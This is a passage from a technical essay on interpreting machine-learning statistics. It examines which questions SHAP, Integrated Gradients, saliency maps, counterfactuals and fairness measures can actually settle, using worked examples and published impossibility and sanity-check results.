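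Attribution methods can also all give the same wrong answer. For example, a linear risk score with independent features might give chest pain a weight of 2. For a patient whose pain is 3 points above average, SHAP gives chest pain an attribution of 2 × 3 = 6. Replacing the patient's pain with the average lowers the output by 6, and multiplying the gradient by the distance from the average also gives 6. This agreement doesn't justify reading the 6 as the reduction in risk from treating the pain, because all three methods measure how the score depends on pain, not how treatment affects the disease.

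On more complex networks, attribution methods usually disagree, which Bordt and colleagues call divergence. Even if the methods can't all capture the same concept, one may capture it while the others miss it, or several may capture different concepts that share a name, as the two kinds of confirmation do. So divergence doesn't show that every method fails, only that someone has to specify which concept each method is meant to capture.

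### The argument by derivation

The other main strategy is to list properties that any formalisation of the concept should have, then prove that only one candidate has them all. Bordt and colleagues' example is a theorem by the physicist Richard Cox, published in 1946, which supports the view that degrees of belief should follow the laws of probability. Let Bel(V | U) be a number for how strongly someone believes V given U. Cox required two functions, S and F, such that

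Bel(not V | U) = S(Bel(V | U))

Bel(V and V′ | U) = F(Bel(V′ | V and U), Bel(V | U))

In words, the belief that something is false depends only on the belief that it is true. The belief in two things together depends only on the belief in one of them and the belief in the other given the first. For probabilities, the first relation is S(x) = 1 − x and the second is F(x, y) = xy. People usually take the theorem to mean that every system of beliefs that meets these requirements is a probability measure, perhaps on another scale.

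The two requirements are not enough, as *Cox's Theorem Revisited* (Halpern, 1999) explains. Suppose someone has only three degrees of belief, with 0 for impossible, 1 for certain and ½ for everything between. In a race between three horses, they give ½ to each horse winning and ½ to the claim that one of any two will win. Both equations hold, with S(x) = 1 − x and F(x, y) equal to the smaller of x and y. But no change of scale turns these beliefs into probabilities, because it would give each horse the same probability and any pair that same probability too, when a pair's probability must be twice a single horse's.

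Halpern credits an earlier counterexample with the same S and F to Didier Dubois and Henri Prade. Requiring F to be smoother would exclude that counterexample, but *A Counter Example to Theorems of Cox and Fine* had already shown that the theorem fails in finite domains even when F is as smooth as one could require. Jeff Paris gave a rigorous proof by adding a condition that makes the possible degrees of belief come arbitrarily close to every number between 0 and 1. A finite set of possibilities can't satisfy this condition, and many practical problems involve only finitely many. One could add irrelevant events, such as endless coin tosses, to supply enough possibilities, or impose extra equations on S and F. Halpern judges all the known sets of assumptions "rather strong and, arguably, not natural". Even using a single number for belief assumes that a person can always say which of two unrelated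 claims they believe more.

If a formula is derived from axioms, we therefore have to ask whether the axioms capture the concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point about attempts to prove from axioms that Turing machines capture computability. Such a proof convinces only people who already accept that the axioms describe what a person can calculate, and that claim is as informal as the one being proved. A derivation is still useful, because a few simple requirements are often easier to judge than a whole formula.

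SHAP is also based on a derivation. The economist Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only one way of dividing a team's earnings among its members satisfies four axioms: the shares add up to the total, members who add the same amount to every possible team get equal shares, a member who never adds anything gets nothing, and the shares for two jobs together are the sums of the shares for each job. SHAP treats the input features as the members and the change in expected output as the earnings. Bordt and von Luxburg ask which questions about a network a statistic can answer just because it satisfies these axioms. The thermometer example shows why this question is hard to answer.

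Permutation importance violates Shapley's additivity axiom, which requires an input's importance in two combined tasks to be the sum of its importance in each. For the network f = x₁ with correct output x₁, the importance of x₁ is 2. If we add the network and the task to themselves, so that 2x₁ predicts 2x₁, additivity requires an importance of 4, but the squared error makes it 8. An engineer who cares about squared errors has a reasonable concept of importance that doesn't satisfy Shapley's axioms.

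The axioms also don't specify how to calculate the earnings, which here are the network's expected output when only some inputs are known. Suppose the network computes f = x₁, and the two thermometers' readings, x₁ and x₂, always match in the data. Their average is 0, and both now read 1. Learning either reading raises the expected output from 0 to 1, and learning the other then adds nothing, so SHAP gives each thermometer 0.5 even though the network ignores x₂. If the analyst instead fills in an unknown reading at random, regardless of the other, x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. Both calculations satisfy all four axioms, so whether an ignored feature looks important depends on which one the analyst chooses. The uniqueness proof applies only after that choice.

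### Arguments by replacement and by consequences

Bordt and colleagues mention two further strategies in a footnote. One, argument by replacement, substitutes something more concrete for the vague concept and reasons about that. For example, the Dutch book argument for probability replaces degrees of belief with the prices someone would pay for bets. Suppose a person would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. If they buy both, they pay $1.20 and get back $1, so they lose 20 cents whether or not it rains. Prices that obey the laws of probability avoid such sure losses. The argument is convincing about betting prices, but people can hold beliefs they would refuse to bet on, so the link between price and belief still needs a defence.

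An argument by consequences supports a formal concept by showing what one can do with it. Claude Shannon used one in 1948, along with a derivation from axioms, to support entropy as a measure of information. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss, and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has about 0.47. One can therefore compress a long record of the biased coin's tosses to about 47% of its length without losing anything, and no method can do better on average. This made entropy indispensable to engineers, but it doesn't make entropy a measure of information in every ordinary sense, since pure noise has high entropy and a listener learns nothing from it.

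### One word for several concepts

All these strategies assume that there is one concept to capture. Fairness is the best-known case in which that assumption fails. Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 50 would repay in one group but only 20 in the other. Three common measures require, respectively, that:

- the lender approves the same share of each group (demographic parity);
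- the lender approves the same share of those in each group who would repay (equal opportunity);
- the same share of approved applicants repays in each group (predictive parity).

Let b be the share of a group that would repay, r the share of the group that the lender approves, and t the share of those who would repay that it approves. The share of approved applicants who repay is then t · b / r. Demographic parity makes r equal across the groups and equal opportunity makes t equal, but b is 0.5 in the first group and 0.2 in the second. The share of approved applicants who repay is therefore 2.5 times as high in the first group as in the second, so predictive parity fails unless the lender approves nobody who would repay.

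Bordt and von Luxburg cite a similar theorem about risk scores, which Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved in 2016. They conclude that no single statistic addresses fairness in the broad sense. Each measure still has a clear meaning, and an auditor can report all three. It would be a mistake to report one of them as "fairness", because a lender could then choose whichever measure its model satisfies.

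### Establishing a meaning by experiment

If no definition or theorem connects a statistic to a concept, experiments still might. Bordt and von Luxburg compare this to studying a biomarker, a measurable sign of a condition in the body. Doctors can use a protein in the blood as a sign of heart damage without knowing every step that put it there, because studies have compared it with other evidence of damage. Bordt and von Luxburg think a complicated attribution method is a black box in the same sense, and researchers should study it with controlled experiments. They presume that a statistic has no interpretation until someone demonstrates one, and a few attractive examples don't count as a demonstration. The experiments have to show what the method is useful for and under which conditions.

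Experiments can also add to the meaning of a statistic whose definition is already clear. Adversarial robustness measures how well a classifier withstands small, deliberately chosen changes to its input. Experiments showed that a person can fool a classifier by wearing a shirt with the right logo, which no one would have learned from the definition alone.

Bordt and von Luxburg are much more sceptical about benchmarks for explanations. They point out that nobody would collect a set of typical distributions to test whether the mean or the median gives the better interpretation, since both are useful and people know their limits. But benchmarks and controlled experiments differ less than they suggest. If researchers train networks to rely on a known artefact, such as a hospital's mark on an X-ray, and count how often an attribution method highlights it, they have built a benchmark and also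 tested whether the method can answer one specific question. The result is still limited to artefacts like those they planted, just as a blood test validated in adults may mislead doctors about infants.

### Construct validity

Psychologists have dealt with this problem for longer, because nobody can observe intelligence or anxiety directly. They call such an attribute a construct, and construct validity is the evidence that a test score measures it. In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the theory that a construct gets its meaning from a nomological network, a web of expected relations between constructs and observable things. Researchers test the score by checking whether it behaves as this network predicts.

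The main evidence that a score captures a concept is a strong correlation with other measures of the same concept (convergent evidence) and a weak correlation with measures of different concepts (discriminant evidence). In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed collecting both at once by measuring at least two traits, each with at least two methods. Suppose researchers test reasoning and vocabulary, each with both multiple-choice questions and written answers. If the two reasoning tests correlate at 0.3 while the two multiple-choice tests correlate at 0.7, the multiple-choice reasoning scores reflect skill at multiple choice more than reasoning.

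AI researchers often skip these checks. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. Only 53.4% of the benchmark articles offered any evidence of construct validity, and 35.2% compared their results with other benchmarks of similar abilities. A score can also depend on something unintended, as the paper shows with AIME. This mathematics competition bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, and a good score would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

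In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) argues that AI researchers should adopt Cronbach and Meehl's account over two later rivals. Denny Borsboom's causal account requires that the attribute exists and causes differences in scores. Freiesleben thinks this is hard to defend for an attribute like reasoning in a language model, since research on networks' internals has mostly explained narrow behaviours such as addition. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane instead ask whether the evidence supports each conclusion people draw from a score. Freiesleben objects that their account gives little help in working out what "reasoning" means.

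He proposes instead to write down the nomological network before building the test. For reasoning, he starts from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, in which reasoning should correlate with working memory. He also expects reasoning to be independent of emotional intelligence. Researchers then build a benchmark for each narrow task, such as continuing a number sequence, combine the results into a weighted score for reasoning, and compute the correlations across many models.

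If the correlations differ from what the theory predicts, either the benchmark or the theory could be at fault. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because benchmark design is still immature. This is sensible, but it could also lead researchers to keep a theory of human abilities despite evidence that language models work differently, as he accepts they might. Discriminant evidence is also difficult to interpret, because newer and larger models tend to do better at almost everything, so even unrelated abilities will probably correlate across models. Campbell and Fiske's comparison is less affected by this, because it only requires measures of the same trait to correlate more strongly than measures of different traits.

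Borsboom objects to the whole approach, arguing that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". Freiesleben replies that a real cause will produce correlations, so the right pattern of correlations is at least necessary.

The approach also works for statistics of a single network, with correlations computed across inputs or features instead of across models. A measure of importance should be high for features that researchers have made the network use and near zero for features it ignores. It also shouldn't just track pixel brightness or word frequency. The version of SHAP that gave 0.5 to the unused thermometer satisfies all of Shapley's axioms but fails the test for ignored features.

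### The value of a statistic for a decision

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, judge an explanation by how much it improves a stated decision. The researcher must specify the possible actions, the unknown state of the world, the prior probability of each state, and a score for every combination of action and state. In one example, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it is absent, and doing nothing scores a fixed amount, say 0.5.

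If 40% of patients have the disease, a doctor who knows nothing else should never order a biopsy, since that scores 0.5 and ordering one for everybody scores 0.4. A doctor who always knew the truth would average 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. No explanation can therefore add more than 0.2 to the best uninformed decision. Guo and colleagues define three values in this way:

- The theoretic value is the best possible average score with all the input features, minus the best score without them.
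- The human-complementary value is that same best score with the features, minus the best score that an ideal decision-maker could reach from people's unaided decisions alone.
- The behavioural value is people's average score with the explanation, minus their score without it, which researchers measure in a randomised experiment.

Guo and colleagues prove that an ideal decision-maker who already has the input and the prediction gains nothing from an explanation, because the method computes the explanation from those two things. They conclude that explanations can only help people who don't make full use of the information they have. They recommend calculating the first two values before running any experiment with an explanation, since a small value means that the explanation can't help much.

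Guo and colleagues applied this to earlier experiments in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. One group saw heatmaps from LIME, an attribution method that fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour near one input. Another group saw heatmaps that highlighted words at random. LIME raised accuracy by 0.10 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.13), and the random heatmaps raised it by 0.07 (0.03 to 0.10). In experiments on whether product reviews were positive, several other kinds of explanation changed accuracy by between −0.02 and 0.01. Guo and colleagues found that those explanations added almost no information to people's own judgements, so a calculation beforehand could have predicted this result.

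The method also works when the decision is about the network itself. In a small audit, a language model stood in for human auditors and judged whether another model's training data had included toxic comments. The three most important features learned by a sparse autoencoder contained nearly all the available information, but showing the auditor five features improved accuracy by only 0.04. Because the auditor was a language model, the experiment gives little evidence of how much people would gain.

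### Different verdicts on one heatmap

The LIME heatmap meets some of these criteria but not others. Its formula is exact, as Carnap requires, but nobody can judge its similarity to "importance" before deciding which kind of importance matters. The argument by convergence doesn't support it, since other attribution methods often highlight different words. Both the LIME heatmap and random heatmaps meet the decision-theoretic criterion for spotting deceptive reviews.

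Most of the gain also appeared with random heatmaps, whose highlighting had nothing to do with the network. Perhaps any highlighting makes people read more carefully or follow the network's prediction more often. The gain of 0.10 is therefore weak evidence that LIME finds the words the network relied on. It isn't evidence against LIME either, because a heatmap could identify those words perfectly and still not help people who had already noticed them.

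Someone who designs a review-checking tool can reasonably use the decision-theoretic criterion alone. An auditor who wants to report that the network relied on the word "luxury" can't, because that claim is about the network and the experiment measured people's accuracy. The criterion also depends on the chosen score. In response to Jessica Hullman's blog post about the approach, *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, one reader imagined a system that advises a student against studying physics because she would probably regret it. If the explanation is that the department mistreats women, she might enrol in protest. By the system's score, the explanation has made her decision worse, though she may not agree. Hullman accepted that a fuller theory should cover cases in which the stated decision leaves out something people value.

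### Criteria for use

Someone who wants to claim that a statistic measures an everyday concept can work through the following steps:

1. Write down the question in ordinary words, with the network, the inputs and the person who needs the answer. If the word could mean two things that give different values, choose one and name it.
2. Calculate the statistic for a few functions small enough to check by hand, including one that ignores a feature completely. Reject the interpretation if the values contradict the chosen meaning.
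3. If the case rests on axioms, defend each one for this concept and list the choices that the axioms leave open.
4. If the case rests on agreement between methods, look for an assumption that they all share.
5. Before collecting data, predict what the score should correlate with and what it should not. Include the likeliest unintended influence, such as word frequency or question format.
6. Test the statistic on networks where the answer is known, and limit the claim to similar networks and inputs.
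7. If the claim is that the statistic helps people, measure their decisions with it, without it and with a random version.
8. If the evidence falls short, report the number under a literal name, such as "rise in error after shuffling", and leave out the word "importance".

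## Which questions a statistic's value can settle

Suppose an auditor knows the exact value of one statistic and nothing else about a network. Many functions share that value, and together they form its level set. The value settles a question only if the answer is the same for every function in the level set. In symbols, the value s of a statistic S settles a question Q if

Q(f) = Q(g) whenever S(f) = S(g) = s

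A statistic's value leaves a question open if two functions share that value but have different answers. Extra knowledge can help settle the question by ruling out some of the functions with that value. For example, someone who knows that a network is linear can conclude more from the same value than someone who doesn't.

### Five statistics and what they leave open

If a network has an error rate of 10%, we know how often it will be wrong on new cases from the same distribution, but not how well it works for a minority that makes up 10% of the cases. It could make mistakes equally often in every group, or it could be wrong about every member of the minority and right about everyone else. An error rate of 0 would settle both questions, because the network would then make no mistakes in any group.

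If the gradient with respect to a feature isn't 0, it determines which way the output moves after a small enough change to that feature. It doesn't determine how small the change must be, or what effect a large change has. For example, the toy network f = 3 · max(0, 2x₁ − x₂) and the linear function 6x₁ − 3x₂ both output 9 at the input (2, 1), and both have the gradient (6, −3) there. But if x₁ falls to 0, the toy network outputs 0 and the linear function outputs −3.

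The nearest input with a different label, also called a counterfactual explanation, shows the smallest change that flips the answer for one input. For the toy network, which answers "yes" when its output is above 0, the counterfactual for (2, 1) is (0.5, 1). The simpler rule "yes if x₁ is above 0.5" has the same counterfactual for that input. For (2, 3), however, x₁ has to fall to 1.5 to flip the toy network's answer and to 0.5 to flip the simpler rule's.

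A counterfactual doesn't even show whether a larger change in the same direction would work. A network that outputs "no" only when x₁ is between 0.4 and 0.5 also has the counterfactual (0.5, 1), but lowering x₁ to 0 would change the output back to "yes". So a loan applicant who raises their income by more than the counterfactual requires may still be rejected.

An anchor is a condition on a few features under which the network nearly always makes the same prediction. For the toy network at (2, 1), "x₁ is 2" is a perfect anchor because the network answers "yes" for both possible inputs with x₁ = 2. The anchor settles the prediction for those two inputs, but Bordt and colleagues point out that anchors apply only to a specific region of the input space. Another network could have the same anchor and answer "yes" at (0, 3), where the toy network answers "no".

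An additive model is a sum of curves, one for each feature:

f(x) = c + f₁(x₁) + … + f_p(x_p)

All the curves together determine the whole function f, so they settle every question about f alone, such as how a prediction would change if one feature changed. They don't settle whether the model would discriminate against a historically disadvantaged group in deployment, an example from Bordt and colleagues, because that also depends on who applies. If a model approves everyone with an income above €30,000, its curve is the same in every city, but each group's approval rate depends on the share of its applicants who earn more than that.

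### Why "should I trust this model?" fails the test

Bordt and colleagues doubt that any single statistic can formalise a concept as broad as trust. Suppose a network gets 2% of cases wrong. That is good enough for sorting holiday photos but could be disastrous for choosing drug doses. Whether to trust the network therefore depends partly on how much harm a mistake would do. A statistic of the network's function f has the same value in both uses, so it cannot settle this question or any other whose answer can change while f stays the same.

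Even for a single use, trust combines several questions. A network can be accurate on ordinary cases and still be easy to fool, and its error rate on those cases doesn't show whether it is. A hospital does better to ask a narrower question, such as "Will this network miss fewer than 1 in 100 fractures among patients like ours?" It can answer that by measuring the miss rate on a large sample of recent patients, but it still has to decide whether 1 in 100 is acceptable.

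### What attribution scores add up to

For an input with p features, Shapley's rule gives feature j the SHAP score

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] · [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that doesn't contain j. In software, v(S) is usually the expected output when the features in S keep their values and the others are drawn from a baseline distribution, typically the training data. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in S come before j when all the features are put in random order. With two features, both fractions are ½, so the sum is a plain average, as in the toy network.

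Integrated Gradients, another popular method, usually compares the input x with a single baseline input x′, such as a black image. It moves from x′ to x in a straight line, averages the slope for feature j along the way, and multiplies this by the distance that the feature has moved:

φⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∂ⱼf(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, build their argument on two properties that both methods have:

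- Completeness: the scores add up to f(x) − E[f(X)], the output minus its average over the baseline. For the toy network, 3.75 + 2.25 = 9 − 3.
- Linearity: if f is a sum of separate functions of each feature, the score of feature j is the one that the method would give to fⱼ alone.

If t is the only feature, completeness determines its score. With a baseline of t = 0 and an input of t = 1, both methods give f(1) − f(0).

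| Function | Score | Output at t = 1 | Output at t = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| f = 10t(1 − t) | 0 | 0 | −1.1 |
| f = t | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| f = t(3 − 2t) | 1 | 1 | 0.88 |

A score of 0 therefore doesn't settle whether the output depends on t, and a score of +1 doesn't settle whether raising t would raise the output. The slope of t(3 − 2t) falls from 3 at the baseline, t = 0, to −1 at the input, t = 1. Integrated Gradients averages the slope over this range and gets +1, but raising t from 1 to 1.1 would lower the output.

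Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials by Ruishan Liu and others, which concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero "had no effect on the hazard ratio of the overall survival". But a criterion can affect the ratio and still have a Shapley value of zero. Suppose that dropping either of two criteria alone would raise the ratio by 1, while dropping both would leave it unchanged. The Shapley calculation adds the criteria one at a time, in both orders, and averages the change each one makes. Each criterion raises the ratio by 1 when added first and lowers it by 1 when added second, so both Shapley values are 0.

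### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that examples like these exist for every input if the class of possible models is rich enough. They describe the user's task as a hypothesis test. The user sees the scores for one input and has to choose between two hypotheses about what happens when feature j moves by up to δ, such as "the output rises" and "the output falls".

The user can follow any rule h that turns the scores into a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. Let F₀ be the models for which the null hypothesis is true and F₁ the models for which the alternative is true. Bilodeau and colleagues judge the rule by its worst case in each set:

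specificity = the lowest value of 1 − h over F₀

sensitivity = the lowest value of h over F₁

Someone who ignores the scores and tosses a coin gets ½ for both. The theorem states that for every complete and linear method, and every rule,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

so no rule based on the scores can guarantee anything better than the coin.

The theorem has two assumptions. The first is that the feature varies continuously around its current value and the baseline gives some weight to nearby values outside the window of ±δ. When the baseline is the training data, one suitable example is enough. The second is that the class of models includes functions that behave in either of the two ways inside the window and follow straight lines outside it. Large enough networks made of units like the toy network's max(0, ·) can represent any piecewise linear function, so they satisfy the second assumption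 for questions such as "does the output rise or fall?"

The proof works by changing the function outside the window. Let the baseline be 0, the input 1 and the window 0.8 to 1.2. Inside the window, one function rises as f(t) = t and another falls as f(t) = 2 − t, so both equal 1 at the input. Completeness makes each score 1 − f(0), and a straight line can connect either function from the window's left edge to any value at t = 0. If both functions have f(0) = 1, both score 0, and if both have f(0) = −4, both score 5. A user who sees only the score has to treat the two functions alike, so any gain in sensitivity lowers specificity by at least as much. With more features, the proof uses functions that depend on only one of them, and linearity keeps the score the same.

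This worst-case result rules out a guarantee for all models in the class, but training might favour functions for which the scores are more informative. Knowing that the model is linear avoids the problem. The score is then the slope times the input's distance from the baseline average, so dividing by that distance gives the slope.

Wrong signs are also common in some simple families of functions. One example is f(t) = at² − t, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. The input is 1, and the baseline is −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability. The slope at the input is 2a − 1, which is positive when a is above 0.5. The score is 0.36a − 1, which is positive only when a is above about 2.78. The two signs therefore disagree in about 31% of draws. Bilodeau and colleagues derive a minimum of 25% for a family of such examples.

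### Tests on eight datasets

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether trained networks behave better than the worst case, using five tabular datasets (on wine, credit approval, chess, proteins and abalone) and three image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). For each dataset, they trained ten networks with different seeds and calculated attribution scores for 20 test inputs. The classifiers had average accuracies between 80% and 100%.

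The correct answers to both tasks came from running the network on 20 copies of an input, with one feature shifted by up to 10% of its range in either direction. One task, recourse, was to decide whether raising or lowering the feature would increase the output. The other was to decide whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature, as it would be if the network relied on a watermark in an X-ray.

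SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every comparison. Three simpler methods did much better on some tabular tasks: plain gradients, LIME, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. But these three also failed on many tasks, and on images all the methods were close to random guessing.

The failure on recourse is probably due in part to the rule for reading the scores, which took a score above a threshold to mean that raising the feature helps. For the linear function f = 2t with a baseline of 0, the input −1 gets a score of −2, even though raising t helps. The rule therefore fails even on linear models when many inputs lie below the baseline. This may be why Integrated Gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with its average. Few inputs lie below the minimum, so the score nearly always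 has the same sign as the average slope. The experiment is still a fair test of how scores are used in practice, since published work uses their sign and size in this way.

The image results are less informative. Each feature was a single pixel, and a small change to one pixel hardly affects most classifiers. People normally use heatmaps to find whole regions, which the experiment didn't test.

### Querying the model directly

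Someone who wants to know what happens at t = 1.1 can simply calculate f(1.1). Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then running the model as often as the task requires. They also prove how well this works for detecting whether a feature matters. Suppose the slope never exceeds L, and the output changes by at least ε somewhere in a window of length δ. The output then has to differ from its original value over a stretch of about 2ε/L. After n random queries, the probability of having found a change is

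1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

For L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries find the change 92% of the time. There are no false alarms, because a function that stays the same can't return a changed output.

Searching over several features at once takes many more evaluations than checking one feature at a time, which took Bilodeau and colleagues only 20. With ten features and the same numbers, the chance that one query finds the change falls to about 0.4¹⁰, or 1 in 9,500. They calculate that about 20,000 evaluations would give a sensitivity of over 90%. Their SHAP estimates for tabular data used 50,000 evaluations per input, combining 100 baseline samples with 500 subsets of features.

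The guarantee requires knowing L, which people usually don't for a large network. If the output changes only in a very narrow region, queries can easily miss that region. But a query that does reveal a change proves that the feature matters. A SHAP score can't prove this without further assumptions.

### The narrower question that Shapley values answer

Defenders of Shapley values can reply that the scores were never meant to predict what happens at t = 1.1. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define attribution as dividing a single prediction into contributions from its features. They note that most additive methods divide the difference between the prediction and a baseline. They distinguish attribution from asking how the prediction would change if someone intervened on a feature. They also propose a checklist of assumptions for studies to report, since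 every attribution method makes some.

The reply is correct that the scores settle how Shapley's rule divides the difference. But every statistic settles what its own value is, so this justifies using Shapley values only if somebody needs that division.

A statistic's value can answer one question but not another that sounds similar. Suppose an insurer charges smokers €200 extra and 20% of customers smoke, so the average customer pays €40 for smoking. If the premium is a sum of such charges, a smoker's SHAP score for smoking is €200 minus €40, or €160. That is how much of the gap between the smoker's premium and the average comes from smoking. It is not how much the smoker would save by quitting, which is €200.

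The division is harder to use when features interact. For f = x₁x₂, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), each feature gets ½ of the output. But setting either feature to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so its share of ½ doesn't equal the effect of that change.

The choice of baseline can also change the scores a lot, even when their total stays the same. At (2, 1), the toy network's output differs from its average by 6, which SHAP divides into 3.75 for x₁ and 2.25 for x₂. If the baseline is instead the single input (2, 3), where the output is 3, the difference is still 6. But x₂ gets all 6 and x₁ gets 0, because only x₂ differs between the two inputs. Reporting the scores without the baseline therefore leaves the question only partly specified.

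Shapley values are therefore a reasonable way to divide a total when people want it divided and accept the baseline. Running the model with a proposed change is a better basis for advice on what to change.

### How far attribution methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought the raw scores of different methods couldn't be compared, so they looked instead at which features ranked highest, in what order and with which sign.

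Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. For a network that sorts news articles by topic, most pairs of methods agreed on both the word and its rank for fewer than a tenth of their top 11 words. On COMPAS, the data on defendants and reoffending, 10 of the 15 pairs ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. On images, the rank correlation between LIME and KernelSHAP, a way of estimating SHAP scores, was 0.90 when the features were large patches. The correlation was 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which were compared pixel by pixel.

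On COMPAS, plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed strongly with the gradient multiplied by the input, but the two pairs agreed poorly with each other. This is expected from the formulas, because gradients and SmoothGrad measure slopes near the input, while the other two methods also multiply by a distance. For f = 2t at t = −1, the gradient is 2 and the gradient times the input is −2, and both are correct. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) reproduces the COMPAS comparison and also attributes the disagreement mainly to differences in how the methods measure effects, rather than in their quality.

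In a survey by Krishna and colleagues, practitioners rarely resolved conflicts between methods by asking what each one measures. In 86% of responses, they either described an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they had no idea what to do. A majority vote wouldn't help either, since two methods that measure slopes can outvote the one that measures what the user needs.

### The randomisation test for saliency maps

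Attribution scores for images usually appear as a heatmap called a saliency map, and people have often judged these maps by whether they look sensible. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that this can be misleading. They replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and checked whether the maps changed. In a separate test, they trained a new network to memorise shuffled training labels and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network.

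The maps from plain gradients changed substantially in both tests, as did those from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer to highlight broad regions. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative values to zero while calculating the gradient, produced nearly the same map however many layers were random. Its maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all. If a trained and a random network have the same map, we can't use it to answer any question whose answer differs between them, including what the network has learned.

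The Integrated Gradients map of a bird still looked like the bird after several blocks of layers had been given random weights. But when the comparison included the signs of the scores, the correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as randomization began.

Later work made failures harder to interpret. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) pointed out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so even a random network's map may highlight it. They designed tasks in which only part of the picture mattered. In one task, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for a random one, so it passed the test.

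A good score can be just as misleading. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that pure noise scores extremely well on the randomization test, because two unrelated noise maps hardly resemble each other. They also argued that an accurate map should stay partly the same when only the upper layers are randomized. If a pixel has no effect on the lower layers' output, it can't affect the layers above, so its value in the map should be low both before and after randomization. When they blurred parts of images to see which parts affected the prediction, guided backpropagation identified those parts better than plain gradients and Integrated Gradients did.

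Researchers still use the test. *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease detection, applied it to 40 images of apple leaves. After the final classifier's weights were randomized, SmoothGrad's maps had a correlation of 0.75 with the originals, compared with 0.39 for Grad-CAM. The paper concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails the test. Binder and colleagues' argument is a reason for caution about that conclusion, since the layers below the classifier were still intact. When the whole network was randomized, the correlations were much closer, at 0.26 for SmoothGrad and 0.18 for Grad-CAM.

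*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares the complete backward calculations that produce the maps. These calculations differ between trained and randomised networks even when the finished maps look alike, so the last step loses some information about the network.

A map that doesn't depend on a network's weights is useless for debugging the network. Even if it does, it may still not answer the user's question, as happens with SHAP scores for the functions t and t(3 − 2t).

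### Measuring fairness and robustness directly

Auditors have good reason to follow Bordt and colleagues' advice to measure fairness and robustness directly, because attribution scores can miss problems with either. Suppose a lender's network approves everyone in postcode A and nobody in postcode B, and 80% of one ethnic group but only 20% of another live in A. The network ignores ethnicity, so the usual version of SHAP gives ethnicity a score of 0 for every applicant, even though the groups' approval rates are 80% and 20%. Ethnicity would also score 0 if the network approved applicants by coin flips recorded in its input, but then the approval rates would be equal. A score of 0 is therefore compatible with a gap of 60 percentage points and with no gap, while comparing the approval rates distinguishes the two cases.

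The output, gradient and Integrated Gradients score at an input can't settle whether a small change to that input would change a network's answer. For example, suppose a network answers "yes" when f(t) = max(0, 100(t − 1.01)) is above 0.5. At t = 1, all three values are 0 (using a baseline of 0 for Integrated Gradients), as they are for the constant function f = 0. But raising t to 1.02 changes the first network's answer to "yes", while no change to t affects the constant function's answer. An auditor therefore has to search for such changes directly. Finding one proves that the network is fragile, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it is robust.

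Attribution scores can still be useful afterwards. Bordt and colleagues suggest that explanations may help developers work out why a classifier is unfair. A high score for postcode would be a sensible lead, which they could check by changing the postcode and running the network again.

### Questions that are too expensive to answer

Some questions have a definite answer that takes too long to compute. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, studied networks whose input features are all yes or no. Deciding whether changing at most k features can flip a prediction is NP-complete for neural networks, so no known method is fast on every network. For linear classifiers and decision trees, the same question takes only polynomial time. Deciding whether some set of k features fixes a network's prediction, whatever the other features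 are, is believed to be harder still, as is counting how many ways of filling in missing features lead to a "yes". Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham have since studied the complexity of finding circuits inside networks. These are worst-case results, and particular networks may be much easier. When a quick search on a large network finds a counterfactual, that change does flip the prediction, but the search may have missed a smaller one.

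## Probes and what their accuracy shows

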